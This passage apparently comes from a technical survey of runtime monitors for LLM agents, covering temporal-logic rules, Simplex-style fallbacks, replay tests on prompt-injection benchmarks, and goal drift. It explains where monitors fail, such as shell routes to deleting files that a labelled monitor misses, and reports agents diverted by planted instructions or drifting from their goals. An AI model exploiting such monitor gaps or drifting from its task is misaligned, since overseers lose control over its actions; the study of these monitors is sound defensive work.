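Rules about numbers are harder to monitor. One of Winkler and colleagues' examples requires a number to rise at every step and to equal 2 at some point. If the number goes from 0 to 3 in one step, it has risen as required, but it can't reach 2 without falling, so the rule is permanently violated. To detect this, the monitor has to reason about arithmetic as well as the order of events, and no algorithm can do that for every arithmetic rule.

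Winkler and colleagues' method rewrites the rule after each event, keeping only the part that the rest of the run still has to satisfy, instead of building a complete automaton in advance. On rules without arithmetic, it handled 18% more test cases than the automaton method, which ran out of time on large formulas. Running both in parallel handled about 30% more. Where both succeeded, the automaton method was about twice as fast, so it remains the better choice for short rules like the one about deletions.

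### Counting approvals and matching them to files

Suppose each approval now permits only one deletion, so at no point may the agent have made more deletions than the clerk has given approvals. No finite-state monitor can decide this rule for runs of every length. If a monitor has *n* states and reads *n* + 1 traces, consisting of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n* approvals, two of the traces must leave it in the same state. One has *i* approvals and the other has a larger number, *j*. If *j* deletions follow each trace, the one with *j* approvals obeys the rule and the one with *i* breaks it. But the monitor gives the same verdict on both, because it was in the same state when the deletions began.

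An ordinary program avoids the problem by keeping a count in memory. Schneider allows his automata infinitely many states for this reason, and observes that real policies seem to need only modest amounts of storage. If the clerk never gives more than 40 approvals, 42 states are enough, one for each number of unused approvals from 0 to 40 and one for a violation.

The monitor in the table also gives the verdict "true" if the clerk approves the deletion of scan 12 and the agent deletes scan 21, because it receives only the labels "approve" and "delete". To catch the mistake, the monitor must record which scans the clerk approved. With 40 scans, a plain finite-state monitor would need a separate state for every possible set of approved scans, or 2<sup>40</sup> states (about a trillion). A program can store the same information as a list of at most 40 names. Schneider treats access control this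 way, using variables for the current users, objects and rights, and short rules that update them.

The inability to count or match is therefore a limit on the monitor's expressiveness. The trace contains all the information required, so a designer can fix the monitor by giving it more memory.

### Actions that the labels miss

Schneider's guarantee holds only if the monitor receives every relevant step with the right label, the monitor can stop the program, and the program cannot change the monitor's state.

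With an agent, the labels are the part most likely to be wrong. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the definition of "send" must include them all. An agent with a shell has at least as many ways to delete a file. It can use the delete command, run a script, move another file over it, or synchronise two folders with a setting that removes whatever is missing from the source. A monitor that recognises only calls to a "delete file" tool would miss all of these. An agent could delete files this way without trying to avoid the monitor, because synchronising two folders is a normal way to tidy them.

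Giving the agent fewer tools helps. If it has no shell and only one of its tools can delete anything, the label is reliable. The label for an approval should come from the system in which the clerk clicks "approve", since the agent might say the clerk has approved when the clerk hasn't.

The other requirements can fail by accident too. For example, an agent clearing out temporary files might delete the file where the monitor keeps its state. Running the monitor as a separate process with its own storage removes that risk. Even then, the proof shows only that the monitor applies the rule correctly. Tests on recorded runs are needed to find out whether the rule catches the failures that agents actually have.

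### Runs that leave the same trace

More memory can't help a monitor detect an error if the trace doesn't contain the information needed to detect it. The misread invoice 23 was for 910 euros but was scanned as 9,100. In a second version of the task, the invoice really is for 9,100 euros. The agent receives the same text in both versions, so if it also takes the same steps, the two traces are identical even though the total is wrong in the first version and right in the second.

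A monitor that reads only the trace must treat these runs alike. If it raises an alarm, it wrongly flags the good run, and if it stays silent, it misses the bad one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a monitor that raises an alarm on this trace with probability *q* is as likely to flag the good run as to catch the bad one. Its detection rate on such pairs equals its false-alarm rate, so it does no better than chance.

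This puts a ceiling on detection. Suppose a share *u* of failing runs leave traces that healthy runs also leave. A monitor that never flags those healthy runs has a detection rate *d* of at most

$$d \le 1-u.$$

If 20 of 50 failing runs resemble the misread invoice, then no such monitor can catch more than 30 of them.

The argument makes no assumption about how the monitor works, so it applies to both a four-state counter and the largest language model. A language model might flag 9,100 euros because this supplier usually charges about 900. That could usually be correct if such large invoices are rare, but the model would also flag a genuine invoice for 9,100 euros.

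This limit is easy to confuse with the limit on expressiveness. When the clerk approves scan 12 and the agent deletes scan 21, the trace contains both numbers, so a better monitor can catch the mistake. But when the scanner misreads an invoice, the true amount is not in the trace. A designer can also discard information. Cho and colleagues' automata keep only a label for each message, so two runs with very different text can produce the same sequence of labels. A language model that reads the full text may be able to tell those runs apart, in which case it outperforms the automaton because it has more information, regardless of how well it reasons.

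Two runs may also share a trace for a while and differ later. Suppose an agent uploads a large file, asks four times whether the upload has finished, and gets the answer "still processing" each time. OpenHands' repetition rule would now raise an alarm, but the trace so far doesn't show whether the upload is slow or stuck. Similarly, Bauer and colleagues point out that observed states usually contain only some of a system's variables, so seeing the same state twice doesn't prove that the system is in an endless loop. The supervisor can wait for more evidence, but a stuck agent then wastes more time.

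The easiest premise for a designer to remove is that the monitor reads only the trace. If the supervisor also checks an outside reference, such as the purchase order, it receives different information in the good and bad runs. The reference must be independent of the error, because rereading the same faulty scan would only produce 9,100 again. Experiments on silent failures address how many real failures look like healthy runs.

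### The Simplex architecture

A supervisor that stops a bad action also has to do something next. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems, provides a fallback for machines such as vehicles and aircraft. Its advanced controller, which may be a neural network, performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The fallback is a simpler baseline controller that performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in time. A monitor, called the decision module, checks each action that the advanced controller proposes and switches to the baseline controller when necessary.

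The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The decision module therefore has to keep the car in a recoverable state, from which the baseline controller can still avoid a crash.

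Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the exact definition. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the machine takes action *a* in state *s*, and let $\beta(s)$ be the action that the baseline controller would take. The recoverable set *R* is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R.$$

If the baseline controller takes over anywhere in *R*, the machine stays in *R*. The decision module must switch to the baseline controller whenever the proposed action would take the machine outside *R*.

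The safety proof assumes that the machine starts in *R*. At each step, the decision module may accept the proposed action only if the next state is in *R*. If it rejects the action, the baseline controller acts, and by definition the next state is again in *R*. The machine therefore never leaves *R* and never reaches an unsafe state. The proof places no condition on the advanced controller, so engineers can replace or retrain it without redoing the proof.

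The advanced controller can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

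### When a car has to start braking

Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 20 m/s, about 72 km/h. The baseline controller does nothing but brake, at 5 m/s². The car needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ m}$$

to stop, so at this speed it is recoverable if the wall is at least 40 m away.

The decision module checks only once every 0.1 seconds, and the car covers 2 m between checks, so it must switch slightly earlier, when the wall is less than 42 m away. Suppose the checks happen at 45, 43 and 41 m. At 43 m, the car can continue, because it will still have 41 m at the next check. At 41 m, another period at full speed would leave only 39 m, so the decision module switches and the car stops 1 m from the wall.

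The figure of 42 m assumes the car holds its speed until the next check. If the advanced controller could accelerate at 5 m/s² in the meantime, the car would cover slightly more than 2 m and be moving at 20.5 m/s when braking began. The safe distance would then be about 44 m. In general, the margin has to cover the worst action the advanced controller could take before the next check.

The calculation also depends on how hard the car can brake. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop. If the decision module is still set for 5 m/s² and switches 41 m from the wall, the car hits the wall at about 8.5 m/s. The proof is still valid, but only for a car that can brake at 5 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues warn more generally that a guarantee doesn't hold if the real system departs significantly from its model. Engineers can allow for some uncertainty by calculating with the worst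 braking they expect, which makes the car brake earlier than it usually needs to.

Engineers may be unable to calculate the whole recoverable set for a complicated machine. They can instead start with a small set of states they know are safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling in clear airspace. At each check, the decision module simulates the baseline controller and confirms that it would reach that set without an accident.

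### Switching back to the advanced controller

In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller stayed in control until someone re-enabled the advanced controller by hand. Without that step, a car that stopped near a wall would never finish its journey. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture can return control to the advanced controller automatically, and it retrains the neural network while the baseline controller is running.

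The decision module should return control only when there is a comfortable margin. If it did so as soon as the machine was recoverable, the two controllers might alternate every fraction of a second. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that this can itself make a machine unstable. Phan and colleagues use two thresholds for a small simulated rover. At top speed, the rover's decision module switches to the baseline controller if the nearest obstacle would be closer than about 0.41 m after the next step. It returns control once every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for groups of robots, in which the decision module similarly returns control only if the robot would stay within the safe margin for several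 more steps.

Phan and colleagues started the rover from 10,000 random positions in a field of 12 obstacles. The decision module switched to the baseline controller in 456 of these runs, and the neural network learned from the actions that would have been unrecoverable. They tested the network before and after this retraining, without the decision module, from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it reached the target in 865 runs and proposed an unrecoverable action in 100. Afterwards, it reached the target in 970 but proposed an unrecoverable action in 8, so it still needed a supervisor.

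Their other main experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a person with diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar to a dangerous level, and the pump can't take insulin back. The baseline controller can only turn the pump off, so the decision module has to predict the effect of each dose before the pump delivers it. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the neural network. Of the first 400 runs, 250 needed the baseline controller, but none of the remaining 9,600 did.

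These experiments show that the switching works and that a network can learn from the actions its supervisor rejects. The rover and the patient were simulated, so the experiments don't test the most fragile premise, which is that the real system behaves as its model predicts. Phan and colleagues left real systems that depart from their models to later work.

Nesti and colleagues used real hardware, a rover and a motor-driven pendulum that falls over unless it is kept balanced. They ran the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on the same computer, so a fault in one was unlikely to affect the other. The monitor could also switch to the fallback if the network's output came too late. They found that the fallback helped prevent faults caused by the neural network in both the rover and the pendulum.

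### A fallback that nobody has verified

Proving a baseline controller safe can be as hard as building the rest of the system. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof by checking the baseline controller's plans while the machine runs. At every step, the advanced controller proposes an action, and the baseline controller proposes a plan that begins with that action and is meant to end somewhere safe. The decision module simulates this plan and, if it is safe, stores it in place of the previous one. Otherwise, the machine follows the plan already stored.

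In the car example, the plan at 43 m is to drive on for 0.1 seconds and then brake. It needs 42 m, so the decision module accepts it. At 41 m, a new plan of the same kind would also need 42 m, so the decision module rejects it. The car continues with the stored plan, whose next step is to brake, and stops 1 m from the wall as before.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever either controller outputs, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only safe plans. A decision module that rejected every new plan would meet these conditions but be useless. They therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if its actions always leave a safe way out, the baseline controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

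In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two of the aircraft collided when the networks flew them directly. With the decision module in place, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. This design removes the need to prove the fallback safe, but the decision module still needs an accurate model of the aircraft to check the plans.

### The recoverable set of an agent that sends email

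Suppose the invoice agent also emails each supplier to confirm the amount it will pay. The system is in an unsafe state if a supplier has received an email stating the wrong amount. While the email is still a draft, the fallback can simply hold it and tell a clerk. After the agent has sent a wrong email, no fallback can return the system to a safe state.

The recoverable set therefore contains every state in which no wrong email has gone out. This set is easy to define but hard to use. The car approaches the edge of its recoverable set gradually, and its speed and distance show how close it is, but a single tool call can take the agent from completely recoverable to unrecoverable. The decision module therefore has to judge each action in advance, as with the insulin pump. But the pump has a model that predicts how a dose will affect the patient's blood sugar. To judge the email about invoice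 23, the decision module would need the correct amount, 910 euros, which isn't in the trace.

A designer can choose a narrower rule that the supervisor can check. For example, the agent may write only to addresses on the supplier list, the amount must match the purchase order, and a clerk must approve anything over 5,000 euros. When a machine is too complicated for exact equations, Nesti and colleagues similarly set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. The guarantee covers only the chosen rule, so an email that meets all three conditions might still tell the supplier the wrong payment date.

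Another option is to make the action reversible for a while. If an outbox holds each email for ten minutes and the supervisor can delete it during that time, a wrong email in the outbox is still recoverable. Timing matters, as it does for the car. If a check takes up to two minutes and the supervisor looks at the outbox once a minute, it must start checking any email that is more than seven minutes old, because less than two minutes would remain at its next look. The delay helps only if the check can find the error.

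Stopping isn't always a safe fallback. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and an agent may not be able to stop safely halfway through a change. If it has deleted an old entry from the accounts but not yet written the new one, ending the run leaves the accounts incomplete. The fallback has to restore the old entry or finish writing the new one. Black-Box Simplex suggests a way to prepare. Before each change, the supervisor could save a copy of the entry, confirm that it can restore the entry, and only then let the agent proceed. This would work for files and databases that the supervisor controls.

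All of these designs require a way to predict what an action will do. This is the premise of Simplex most likely to fail for an agent. A short equation can describe a car's motion, but a shell command can run any program on the computer, and a tool call can start a process in another company's system. For local changes, the supervisor can run the action on a copy of the files instead of using a model to predict the result. It can't test an email to a supplier this way, because it can't reproduce how the supplier would respond.

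## Rules and automata tested on recorded agent runs

Researchers can easily test whether a monitor's rules catch real failures by running the monitor over agent runs that others have already recorded and labelled. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests hand-written temporal rules this way. Its recordings come from security benchmarks, where the harm is deliberate, so its detection rates don't measure how often the rules would catch accidents. However, many of the reasons the rules worked or failed also apply to accidents.

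### From a recorded run to a verdict

In a replay, a program converts each recorded run into a stream of events. The monitor reads the stream and either raises an alarm or does not, and the researchers compare its verdict with the benchmark's label for the run. No agent runs during the replay, so every monitor receives the same behaviour.

Kekatos and colleagues used two main collections. In AgentDojo, agents do office tasks such as paying bills and answering email, and some runs include a planted instruction meant to divert them. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one at a time but end in a harmful step.

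The conversion discards most of each run. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and deletes the entry. The searching and reading match no rule, so the stream contains only an approval and a destructive action. The "approval" is the agent's own call to a tool with "confirm" in its name, not a person's consent. The monitor does not flag the deletion because the approval came before it. This is a miss, since every STAC chain ends in harm.

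Dropping events can also change what a rule means. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives the example of a rule that counts events since the last approval. If the conversion removes some of those events, an old approval looks recent.

A replay doesn't rerun the task with the flagged call blocked, so it can't show how the agent would have responded. The agent might have asked for approval, tried another tool, repeated the call or given up. A false alarm in a replay therefore doesn't show that the agent would have failed its task.

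Ferrando describes a related problem that appears only in live use. The deletion monitor described earlier stays in its "violated" state forever after one unapproved deletion. That is correct for a recording, in which the deletion happened. In a live system, the supervisor would have blocked the deletion, and the agent might then have obtained approval and tried again. The monitor would still reject this legitimate second request. Ferrando instead proposes a monitor that compares each new request with the actions the agent has actually completed.

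*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the same finite automaton to block live calls and to grade recordings. Each automaton comes from a contract, which pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid refund limits, and guarantee that the agent's refunds stay within them. If the service fails, the monitor records a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

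Xiao and colleagues prove that the live and recorded verdicts agree for safety properties if the assumption holds. The verdicts can differ for a rule with no deadline, such as "after every refund, notify the customer". A grader can fail a finished recording that lacks the notification, but a live monitor has no single call to block.

### Five rules about approval

Kekatos and colleagues wrote their rules in metric first-order temporal logic and checked them with an existing monitor called MonPoly. This logic adds time limits and variables to LTL, so a rule can refer to "an approval for this payee in the last 24 hours". Their rule for destructive actions is

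$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall a\,\big(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{approved}(a)\big),$$

where **O** means "at some earlier point". Four more rules of the same form cover switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. A list of keywords assigns each tool to a class, so a tool with "delete" in its name counts as destructive.

On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful action in 347 of the 483 chains (71.8%). Nearly all the missed chains ended in an action outside the five classes, such as editing a spam rule. Three other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of chains, so the misses came from the rules and labels rather than from a fault in MonPoly.

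Kekatos and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs by a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of the 123 benign runs (29.3%). With so few benign runs, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 22% to 38%. If one run in twenty were harmful, only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

The results varied widely between AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, called suites:

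| Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In the banking suite, the attack and the assigned task usually both involve sending money, so a rule that flags unapproved payments flags almost everything. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could help select runs for human review but shouldn't block actions automatically.

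In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call, typically one tool call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at the harmful call, and in 29.9% there was no alarm. Some of the early alarms may have been coincidental, because the rules also flag ordinary payments and emails that are part of the user's task. On STAC, the rules raised an alarm before the last step in only 11.8% of chains, and the first alarm came at the last step in 61.5%. In those cases, a hook that checks each call before it runs could still prevent the harm, but a program that reads the log afterwards could not.

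The rules did much worse on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. They flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful content, such as bad advice or private information, which a monitor can't detect from the type of action alone.

### Why the rules only detected types of action

The five rules depend on whether an approval came earlier, but the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals because the user sends only one message, at the start. The condition "no earlier approval" is therefore always true, and the rules raise an alarm whenever the agent uses a risky type of tool. A plain keyword list would have produced the same alarms. STAC's users do send further messages, but Kekatos and colleagues found clear permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains.

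Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 runs from τ-bench to check whether approvals are simply hard to record. In this customer-service benchmark, the agent must ask for confirmation before it changes a record. The user clearly gave permission before the change in 52.5% of the runs. The approval rules could therefore work as intended on τ-bench, but the benchmark has no attack labels, so they couldn't measure how well the rules detect attacks.

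AgentDojo records some useful history, including whom the account holder has paid before. Kekatos and colleagues used this history in a narrower payment rule, which raises an alarm only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. In the banking suite, this reduced the benign runs flagged from 11 to 6 of 25. Detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. When they pooled 700 benign banking runs from many models, the narrower rule removed the alarm from 75 of them. An equivalent rule for the invoice agent would also flag an accidental payment to a mistyped account number.

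Labelling mistakes also affected the results. The approval keywords originally included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matched tools with "slack" in their names. The monitor therefore treated 595 calls to those tools as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in the same runs. It also counted looking up past transactions as moving money. Correcting both mistakes raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of benign runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

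Kekatos and colleagues made these corrections after their first measurements, so they also tested other ways of labelling the tools while keeping the rules' logic the same. Depending on the labels, the rules flagged 69.0% to 79.9% of successful attacks and 26.0% to 43.9% of benign runs.

They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

- the time, the session, and who acted;
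- the tool, the action, the object and the recipient;
- the source of the information and how far the monitor should trust it;
- an approval number;
- the state before and after the action.

An approval number would let a monitor match each approval to one deletion and detect, for example, that the clerk approved deleting scan 12 but the agent deleted scan 21. Timestamps would allow rules with deadlines. On a log that the testers wrote themselves, MonPoly accepted an export of data 12 hours after the owner's consent and flagged the same export when the consent was 48 hours old. This shows that the logic can express such a rule, but not that the rule would catch many real failures. The new fields won't help if the user never has a chance to approve anything, as in AgentDojo. The monitor also needs a trustworthy record of events, since any rule about history relies on it.

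### Automata built from past runs

Cho and colleagues built their automata from past runs rather than from hand-written rules. They usually label a message with the name of the tool it calls or, if the agent acts by writing commands, with a category based on the command's first word. In their example, a coding run with 47 messages becomes a sequence of 11 labels.

They then combine the sequences into a prefix tree, in which runs share a path until their labels differ. For 2,000 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, the tree had 59,510 states. Merging equivalent states reduced it to 25. Construction took less than a second on each of the twelve datasets.

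Each automaton has one state per label plus a starting state, so its small size (7 to 43 states) depends mainly on how Cho and colleagues label the messages. Its current state records only the latest label.

These automata describe agents' behaviour well. On every dataset, they scored at least 0.997 for fitness on runs not used to build them, where 1 means the automaton can follow the runs completely. They also rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose labels had been shuffled. On one task, a single automaton perfectly fitted runs by four language models.

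### A good fit doesn't reveal failure

Fitness did not separate failed runs from successful ones, because both fit the automaton almost perfectly. As a failure score, it had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

In the invoice task, for example, a healthy run reads 40 invoices, writes a total and finishes. The automaton learns that a read can follow a read, a write can follow a read, and the agent can finish after a write. A run that reads only 37 invoices has the same transitions, so the automaton accepts it too.

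To predict failure, Cho and colleagues had to extract more information from each run: how often it visited each state, how long its messages were, how many errors it contained, and how surprising its moves were. They used these measurements to train a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on runs labelled as successes or failures. Because the classifier learns from labelled failures, it is closer to a learned monitor than the automaton alone is, though it isn't a neural network.

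The classifier's AUROC was 0.941 on a telecom customer-service dataset, 0.903 on web tasks from WebArena, 0.799 on SWE-agent and 0.70 on another coding dataset. On SWE-agent, features based on the automaton scored 0.790, compared with 0.659 for run length alone, so the classifier was doing more than identifying long runs.

These scores are for complete runs, but a supervisor has to act before a run ends to save the remaining work. On SWE-agent, the strongest predictor of success was whether the agent ever submitted its solution, which 94.8% of successful runs and 55.7% of failed runs did. A supervisor can't use that predictor a third of the way through a run, but Cho and colleagues report that the automaton features provided 92% of the full-run signal by the halfway point.

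They also built a simpler monitor for live use. Once a run has visited enough different states, the monitor raises an alarm if the agent repeats itself too much. A quarter of the way through each run, it distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.66. On SWE-agent, it raised its alarm after 32% of the run, with a detection rate of 95.5% and a precision of 85.9%.

Those last figures are weaker than they look because 84% of the SWE-agent runs failed. Among 1,000 such runs, 840 would fail and 160 would succeed. The monitor would flag about 802 of the failures and, at a precision of 85.9%, about 132 of the successes. A supervisor that stopped every flagged run would lose more than four-fifths of the successful ones.

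Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every run gives a slightly better F1 score (0.914) than their monitor does (0.904). F1 combines precision and detection rate. They argue that AUROC, which measures ranking, is a better measure because the monitor is meant to warn early. Its AUROC of 0.66 shows some early signal, but not enough at this threshold to justify stopping a run automatically.

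### Hand-written rules in a running agent

Three other systems supervised agents live, so their developers could measure how many tasks the agents still completed. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) and AGENT-C (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*) use hand-written rules. *ProbGuard* uses a Markov chain fitted to past runs.

| System | What people specify | What past runs provide | Tasks completed without and with the monitor |
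|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A trigger, a condition and a response for each hazard | Nothing | 58.6% and 54.3% of safe household tasks |
| AGENT-C | The required order of calls, and conditions on stored data | Nothing | 76.5% and 80.5% of retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting only those completed within policy |
| ProbGuard | Unsafe states, the facts to track, and impossible moves | The probability of each move, from 30 runs per task | 59.4% and 10.4% if it stops the agent, or 47.7% if it warns the agent (strictest setting) |

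The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests define a completed task differently.

Before the agent transfers money, an AgentSpec rule might check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or have the language model reconsider. In a simulated household, one rule stops the agent before it pours liquid onto anything outside a list of suitable objects, such as houseplants. The rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, but the agent also failed to complete about one in thirteen of the safe tasks it would have completed without them.

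However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests. The results show that AgentSpec can express rules against known hazards, but they don't show how many unexpected hazards it would catch.

Wang and colleagues also gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The rate was 91% without two categories in which the agent never wrote the flaw the rule was meant to catch. They inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

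AGENT-C's rules can refer to stored data as well as to earlier calls. For example, a shop's agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer's identity and that customer owns the order. The owner's name may be missing from the trace, so AGENT-C checks the shop's records. Before each tool call, a logic solver determines whether the call would break a rule, and if it would, the language model has to generate a different call.

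With AGENT-C, every run followed the written rules because a call that breaks a rule never runs. This doesn't show that the rules cover the shop's whole policy. On retail tasks, the open model Qwen3-32B followed the policy in 37.7% of runs without supervision and in 84.1% with AgentSpec.

The effect of AGENT-C on task completion is harder to interpret. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. By this measure, AGENT-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate on retail tasks by about four percentage points. But the unsupervised agent broke the policy in 7% of runs, and any tasks it completed in those runs counted as failures. The entire gain could therefore come from tasks that the agent was already completing while breaking the policy.

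AGENT-C wasn't always ahead either. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, it completed 35.8% of them within policy, compared with 38.7% for AgentSpec. Its runs with that model also took 44% longer on average than runs without supervision.

### ProbGuard and the cost of stopping early

*ProbGuard* tries to intervene before the agent reaches the point where a hand-written rule would apply. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The designer defines that situation as unsafe and chooses the facts that make up a state, such as whether the stove is on and where the robot is. ProbGuard then counts how often past runs moved from each state to each other state. It estimates the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* as

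$$\hat P(s' \mid s) = \frac{n_{ss'} + 1}{n_s + k_s},$$

where $n_{ss'}$ is the number of times the runs made that move, $n_s$ is the number of moves they made from *s*, and $k_s$ is the number of moves that the designer considers possible from *s*. The added 1 stops a possible move from having a probability of zero just because no run made it. If the robot made 30 moves from a state with four possible next states and never moved to the unsafe one, the estimate for that move is 1/34, or about 3%.

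ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the rest of the run stays safe. In one example, the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The estimated chance of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

This estimate assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. If the designer leaves how long the robot has been away out of the state, the estimate may be wrong, and collecting more runs won't fix it. Thirty runs is also a small sample. According to ProbGuard's analysis, household tasks would need at least 530 runs for its strongest guarantee of accuracy to within 0.1 at 95% confidence.

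The threshold strongly affects the false-alarm rate. In simulator tests of a driver that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic, a threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms in six kinds of safe scenario. The false-alarm rate rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The longest average warning before a violation, 38.66 seconds, came at 0.7, a setting that would be useless in normal driving. At 0.3, the average warning ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, depending on the scenario.

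The household tests measured both unsafe runs and completed tasks. For comparison, the last column below shows the share of tasks that would remain if the same unsafe rate were reached by cancelling runs at random before they began.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with random cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| Stop, 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 42.6% |
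| Stop, 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 31.2% |
| Stop, 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 7.6% |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 20.6% |

Stopping the agent was better than cancelling runs at random, but at the strictest setting it prevented 38 unsafe runs in every 100 and lost 49 completed tasks. Warning the agent at the same threshold prevented 27 unsafe runs and lost only 12 completed tasks. Many agents could evidently finish safely after a warning, which a replay of recorded runs could not have shown. But warned agents still reached an unsafe state about five times as often as those ProbGuard stopped, so warnings alone would be a poor choice where an unsafe action can't be undone.

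## Experiments on detecting behavioural drift

An agent that drifts keeps making well-formed tool calls, so a rule that counts errors or repetitions may miss the drift. Statistical monitors test instead for changes in the agent's behaviour. To measure how quickly such a monitor reacts, researchers need to know when the drift began, which is harder to establish than the time of a crash.

### When drift begins

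Most tasks have more than one right way to do them. The invoice agent can read the files in any order, or open one twice, and still do its job. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, therefore compare a run with the whole set *G* of faithful ways to do the task. Drift begins where the run stops matching any of them. If $x_i$ is what the agent reads and writes at step *i*, counting from zero, the onset is

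$$d = \max\{k : \text{for some } g \in G,\; x_i \equiv g_i \text{ for every } i < k\},$$

where ≡ ignores harmless differences, such as the order of independent reads. Up to step *d* − 1 the run could still have been a faithful one, and step *d* rules that out. (Their published condition can also hold at earlier steps, so this version takes the latest.)

Suppose the agent has read 12 invoices when it opens the supplier list, notices some old addresses and starts to correct them. A faithful run might also open the list, because an invoice might lack a supplier's name, but it would not change an address. The onset of drift is therefore the first correction, even if the agent had already stopped reasoning about the task one step earlier.

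A live monitor can't apply this definition, because nobody can list every faithful run. Experimenters avoid the problem by injecting a failure at a step they choose. El Hamraoui and colleagues' system takes a suspected onset from an outside detector and works backwards from it, so their work doesn't test detection either. They also point out that a drifted agent may return to the task for a few steps and then leave it again, so the trace after the onset can contain normal work.

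A late alarm gives a drifting agent more time to make changes that a rollback can't undo. How late the alarm comes depends partly on how fast the agent drifts. In an abrupt goal change, an agent checking invoices may switch to the address list in a single step. In slow goal drift, it might add a little more commentary on each supplier until it is mostly writing credit reports. A change across sessions may not show in any one run, for example if the agent checks slightly fewer invoices each month.

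*Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language-model agents, found that every agent it tested drifted more in long tasks with competing goals and pressure to change course. In a stock-trading simulation, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most newer models kept to their goal under similar pressure, but often drifted too when their context contained the work of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Neither study measures how often agents drift by accident. The second suggests that when a supervisor replaces a drifting agent, the replacement may continue the drift if it inherits the old transcript.

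### The cumulative-sum alarm

A change too small to notice in one step may be obvious over twenty. The statistician E. S. Page published a way to add up such evidence in 1954, for use in industrial inspection. Let $z_t$ be how far a measurement at step *t* lies above its healthy average, in standard deviations. The measurement might be the length of the text that the agent writes between tool calls. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, starts at zero and follows

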